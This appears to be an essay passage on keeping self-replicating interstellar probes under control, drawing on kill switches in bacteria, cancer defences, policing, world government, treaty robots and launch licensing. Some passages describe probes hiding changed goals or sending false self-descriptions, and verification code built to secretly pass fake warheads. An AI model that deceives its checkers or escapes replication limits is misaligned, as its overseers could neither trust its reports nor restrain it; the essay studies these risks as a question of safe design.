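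Freitas and Merkle point out that living cells also use the broadcast architecture. The nucleus sends out messages, and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them. Because ribosomes build whatever a message describes, a virus can get a cell to make more viruses. A constructor could reject a false broadcast by checking a digital signature, but it would need the computing power that the design leaves out.

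Distance is a further problem because a sender many light-years away would receive reports years late and could not react promptly when a drill broke. A sufficiently powerful transmitter could still send the machines their instructions, since 10^12 bits take less than 12 days to send at a million bits per second. A relay at each star could store the description and direct the local machines without the long delay, but the relay and machines together would then amount to an ordinary self-replicating probe, with a description that could mutate. The same would be true of a constructor that acquired a memory and recorded the broadcast.

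### Engineered bacteria as a test

Biologists have built limits of this kind into living cells, to stop engineered bacteria from surviving outside their intended environment. The US National Institutes of Health recommends that fewer than one cell in 100 million escape. One common method is a kill switch, usually a gene for a poison that the cell makes when conditions change. In 2017 Finn Stirling, Pamela Silver and colleagues described a switch that kills *E. coli* in the cold, for instance after it leaves an animal's body. After ten days in the guts of mice, fewer than one cell in 100,000 escaped, which was a good result for a kill switch but well short of the recommended standard.

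In 2015 Daniel Mandell, George Church and colleagues redesigned essential proteins in *E. coli* to work only if they contained an artificial amino acid, which the bacteria could not get in nature. The team tested about a trillion cells of its best strains and found none that could grow without the amino acid.

The difference is partly due to how many mutations allow escape. A cell can escape a poison by breaking a gene, which many mutations can do. To escape dependence on an artificial nutrient, it has to make several proteins work without the nutrient. A generation counter is like the poison gene, since any damage that disables it removes the limit, whereas a need for chips from home is like the artificial nutrient. Builders should therefore prefer limits that a probe can escape only by gaining an ability. This advice is less useful for probes that can redesign themselves, because they can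 gain abilities on purpose.

Each use of an imperfect kill switch makes the next use less effective, because cells with broken switches survive and multiply. Sweeps by security software likewise leave behind the copies that evade them. Suppose a culture has ten billion cells, one cell in 100 million has a broken switch, and one normal cell in a million survives by luck. The first use leaves about 100 cells with broken switches and 10,000 normal ones. If both kinds grow at the same rate until the culture is back to ten billion, about 1% of its cells will have broken switches, and they will make up nearly all the survivors of the second use.

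| Use of the switch | Cells with a broken switch beforehand | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | About 10,000 |
| Second | 99 million | 99 million |
| Third | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The first use kills all but one cell in a million. It also raises the broken type's share from one cell in 100 million to one in a hundred. The second use leaves almost only broken cells, so the third does almost nothing.

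Copies with a broken kill switch can spread even if nobody triggers the switch. The microbiologists S. M. Knudsen and O. H. Karlström found in 1991 that their kill switch leaked a little poison during normal growth, which slowed the cells that carried it. Cells with a broken switch grew faster and became more common. They improved the switch by reducing the leak and adding a second copy of the poison gene. Any limit on probes that uses up time or material even when it isn't triggered has the same flaw, because probes that lose the limit can reproduce faster.

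If the bacterial rates applied to probes, a galactic expansion of 100 billion copies would produce about 1,000 runaway probes at one escape per 100 million copies. At one per trillion, there would be roughly a 10 percent chance of a single runaway. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured the share of cells that escaped from a culture, not the rate per copying. It still suggests that a limit good enough for a laboratory would fail in an expansion of this size, where a single escape can defeat it.

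### How bodies restrain their cells

Large animals have too many cells to rely on every one working properly, so they have layers of defence. Many cells with damaged DNA stop dividing or destroy themselves, often under the control of a protein called p53. Like a kill switch, this defence has to work inside the cell that has gone wrong, and about half of human cancers carry a mutation in the p53 gene.

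Elephants have dozens of times as many cells as humans, but they do not get far more cancer, as they would if every cell had the same risk of starting a tumour. This puzzle is named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. In 2015 researchers reported that elephants have about 20 copies of the p53 gene where humans have one, and that their cells are quicker to destroy themselves after DNA damage. Bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, seem to rely more on unusually good DNA repair. Recent surveys suggest that larger species get somewhat more tumours, but far fewer than their size would predict.

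The immune system stops faulty cells from the outside. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and T cells kill those whose fragments look foreign. A cancer cell can hide from T cells by displaying no fragments, but immune cells called natural killer cells attack cells that lack the usual markers. People who take drugs to suppress their immune systems after an organ transplant get cancer about twice as often as other people. Much of the increase is in cancers caused by viruses, so the figure does not measure how well the body polices its own mutant cells.

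Bodies are therefore good evidence that copies can restrain other copies, at least for decades and at close quarters. A body also has an advantage that an expansion lacks, because nearly all its cells leave no descendants after it dies. Sperm and eggs carry the lineage forward, but a tumour normally dies with the animal. One exception is a contagious cancer in dogs, which began in one animal thousands of years ago and whose cells still pass from dog to dog during mating.

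### Policing across light-years

Blood carries immune cells around the body in about a minute, whereas a tumour usually takes weeks or months to double in size. Warnings and help therefore travel much faster than the threat. Probes would have part of this advantage, since radio signals travel faster than they do. Suppose a probe turns greedy, a neighbour notices at once, and both the warning and the greedy probe set out for a settled star ten light-years away.

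| Speed of the greedy probe (share of light speed) | Warning time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 years |
| 50% | 10 years |
| 99% | 37 days |

If the probes travel at a tenth of light speed, the defenders have decades to prepare. Even if the fault went unnoticed for 50 years, they would have 40 years left. Competition that rewards speed would remove most of this margin.

Policing is harder at the frontier, where no probe ahead can receive the warning and police would have to catch the mutant from behind. If the mutant advances at 10 percent of light speed with a 100-year head start, and the police average 11 percent, they catch it 1,100 years after it set out, 110 light-years away. If the mutant line doubles every century, there are by then about 2,000 probes to catch. The police would have to multiply as well, and would probably use as much material as the mutants. Like the predators in Wiley's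 argument, they would never catch a mutant that advances as fast as they do.

Police also need a reliable way to identify offenders. Comparing descriptions would reveal copying errors but not changes to goals stored in a logbook, and a dishonest probe could send a false description. Launches are harder to hide because an interstellar engine releases an enormous amount of energy. If the rules allowed two launches per star, observers in neighbouring systems could count them without relying on the probe's own reports. But they would see a third launch only years later, when the extra probe was already on its way.

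Police probes would make many mistakes in a large population. If they inspected each of 100 billion probes once and wrongly identified one in a million as a mutant, they would destroy 100,000 faithful probes. Similarly, the human immune system sometimes attacks healthy tissue, causing diseases such as type 1 diabetes. A police probe that could no longer recognize its relatives could do more damage. Like the mutants in Chen and colleagues' model, it would already have the equipment to take them apart, and it could use the parts to build more of its kind.

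Policing is therefore most promising behind the frontier, among slow probes whose neighbours can watch them. It cannot replace reliable copying, because a few mutants at the leading edge could outrun it.

### One authority for the whole expansion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution that only a singleton could reliably stop evolution from taking a harmful course. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It might be a democratic government, a dictatorship, a machine or a self-maintaining moral code that everyone shares. Bostrom worried that beings who gave up play, art and perhaps consciousness to work and reproduce more efficiently would outcompete those who kept them. Taxes and subsidies could reverse the advantage, but only if nobody could opt out, since any group that did would grow faster than the rest.

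A capital on Earth could not run a galaxy, because its orders would take tens of thousands of years to arrive. A singleton on that scale would need agents at every star who made the decisions the capital would have made. Those agents would have to keep the same goals through copying and learning, so the singleton would still need the defences against goal mutation that it was meant to back up. It would add a common rule and, behind the frontier, someone to enforce it.

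In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats a world government as one of several ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because farming fed more people per acre, even though early farmers were less healthy and worse fed. Assadi's possible futures include a race for space like Hanson's.

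Assadi argues that competition will decide the future only if three things are all missing: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, and technology that strongly favours defence. If any one of them exists, people at least have a chance to choose. If none does, it is hard to see what would stop competition. The probability that all three are missing is therefore a minimum for the probability that competition decides the future. As an example with invented numbers, if the first has a 70 percent chance of being missing, the second a 60 percent chance given that the first is, and the third a 50 percent chance given that both are, the minimum is 21 percent.

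Assadi concludes that someone would need to be very confident in at least one of the three conditions to dismiss the danger. A little less confidence could be enough, since a person who gave each condition a 78 percent chance of holding, even after the others had failed, would put the minimum risk at about 1 percent. But that person would have to believe the third condition would probably hold even after the first two had failed, and the failures might well have a common cause.

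### Claims to unsettled systems

A strong defence protects settlers who already hold a star, but the race Hanson describes is for stars that nobody holds, where he assumes no one enforces property rights. If settlers could own a system before they reached it, they would have no reason to burn fuel to arrive first.

The rule for granting claims matters as much as enforcement. In 1889 the US government opened land taken from Native Americans in Oklahoma to whoever reached each plot first. Thousands of people raced for plots, and some slipped in early. When it opened more land there in 1901, it held a lottery instead, so speed no longer helped. A law that gave each star to the first probe to land on it would also encourage a race. To avoid that, settlers would have to divide the stars some other way, perhaps by lottery or auction before launch.

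Assadi takes an example of such a rule from Ostrom's research. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited licences, numbered the fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored the system themselves. Settlers could copy the lottery but not the daily rotation, and the owner of a distant star might not learn of a trespasser for decades.

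Rivals might solve the problem of distance by sending an enforcer ahead. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", an idea from Bostrom and Carl Shulman for robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. A treaty probe could wait at each star and hand it over only to the rightful owner. In the contest between two equal groups, where each burned a quarter of a galaxy, both would gain from such an arrangement if it used less than a quarter of a galaxy's resources from each.

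The builders would have to trust a machine that a rival had helped to design. In a 2015 programming contest that Assadi recounts, entrants wrote software for checking nuclear warheads that looked correct but contained a deliberate flaw. The winning program secretly changed how much data it examined, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. Treaty probes would also have to reach every star before the settlers did, so they would have to reproduce and travel at least as fast, and a mutant among them would already have a head start.

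### Whether settled space would be at war

The philosopher Phil Torres doubts that any authority could keep the peace in space. In a 2018 essay for Nautilus, he argues that settlers will diverge into species with different minds and cultures, which will find it hard to trust one another. Each will arm itself in case of attack, and its neighbours will see the weapons as a threat. A central government could not respond in time, since a message to the star Gliese 581, for example, takes about 20 years and a ship at a quarter of light speed takes about 80. Deterrence might fail too, because a victim with many possible enemies could not be sure whom to punish.

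In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), the philosopher John Danaher reports Torres's conclusion that any delay in colonizing space is desirable. Danaher replies that isolation might make conflict less likely, because settlements that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. He also objects to basing policy on a chain of barely plausible events, since that could justify almost any precaution.

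Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An invading fleet would be far from its supplies, and the defenders could destroy whatever it had come to take, as Sandberg also assumes. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Cirkovic also dismisses the idea of a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than the entire mass of 3,000 Suns could yield, and it would take tens of millions of years.

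These are strong replies to the fear of constant war, but they don't address the overuse of shared resources. If settlers avoid one another's stars because empty ones are easier to take, they are in the race Hanson describes, and they could use up a galaxy without ever fighting. Isolation also makes it harder for them to restrain one another.

Cirkovic's other main argument is weaker. He expects civilizations that move beyond biology to leave behind natural selection and the aggression it produced, but Lewontin's conditions for selection do not require biology. Cirkovic relies on this himself when he expects a machine whose goal is to make as many spaceships as possible to defeat one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The winner would then fill the universe with its own values, much as a greedy variant would spread.

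He is more persuasive about scale. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours. Those between nearby stars take years or decades, which he compares to delays in ancient empires. Delays of thousands of years arise only when settlement spans much of the galaxy. An authority that could not police the galaxy might still be able to control launches from one planetary system.

### The case against concentrated power

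A power strong enough to stop every greedy probe could also stop everyone else. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning about a totalitarian world government. With no free country for comparison, its leaders and subjects might never see evidence of a better way to live. The government could stagnate without falling behind a rival, and stagnation might make it more secure. Hanson has suggested that a world government might also decay from within, as old organizations and software often do, and have no competitor to replace it.

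Cirkovic objects on moral grounds that if the risk of war justified suppressing diversity among settlers, it would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, where enemies can reach each other more easily. He notes that many of the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity, and he suspects that every realistic singleton might be repugnant for this reason. That is too sweeping, because a rule against unlimited copying need not dictate how anyone lives. But a government that began with such a rule would have the means to add others, and a mistake in its goals would affect everyone under its power.

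It is also unclear whether anyone could set up a suitable authority. Assadi notes that if competition has shaped history more than deliberate choice, attempts to change course may not achieve much. Assadi suggests that agreements among many powers may be a more promising aim than a world government, since they carry less risk of tyranny.

The most defensible proposal is probably for several independent powers to jointly license the launch of self-replicating probes and control nothing else. Müller and colleagues want people to keep central control over the reproduction of AI systems, and a licensing body would apply the same idea to probes. Inspectors could work within hours of every launch site, and a launch big enough to reach another star would be hard to hide. They would need to examine each probe's design before launch, because they could do little afterwards.

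A licensing body would still have to last as long as anyone could launch a probe. If it had a one-in-1,000 chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Even if a later government restored licensing, it could not recall probes launched in the meantime.
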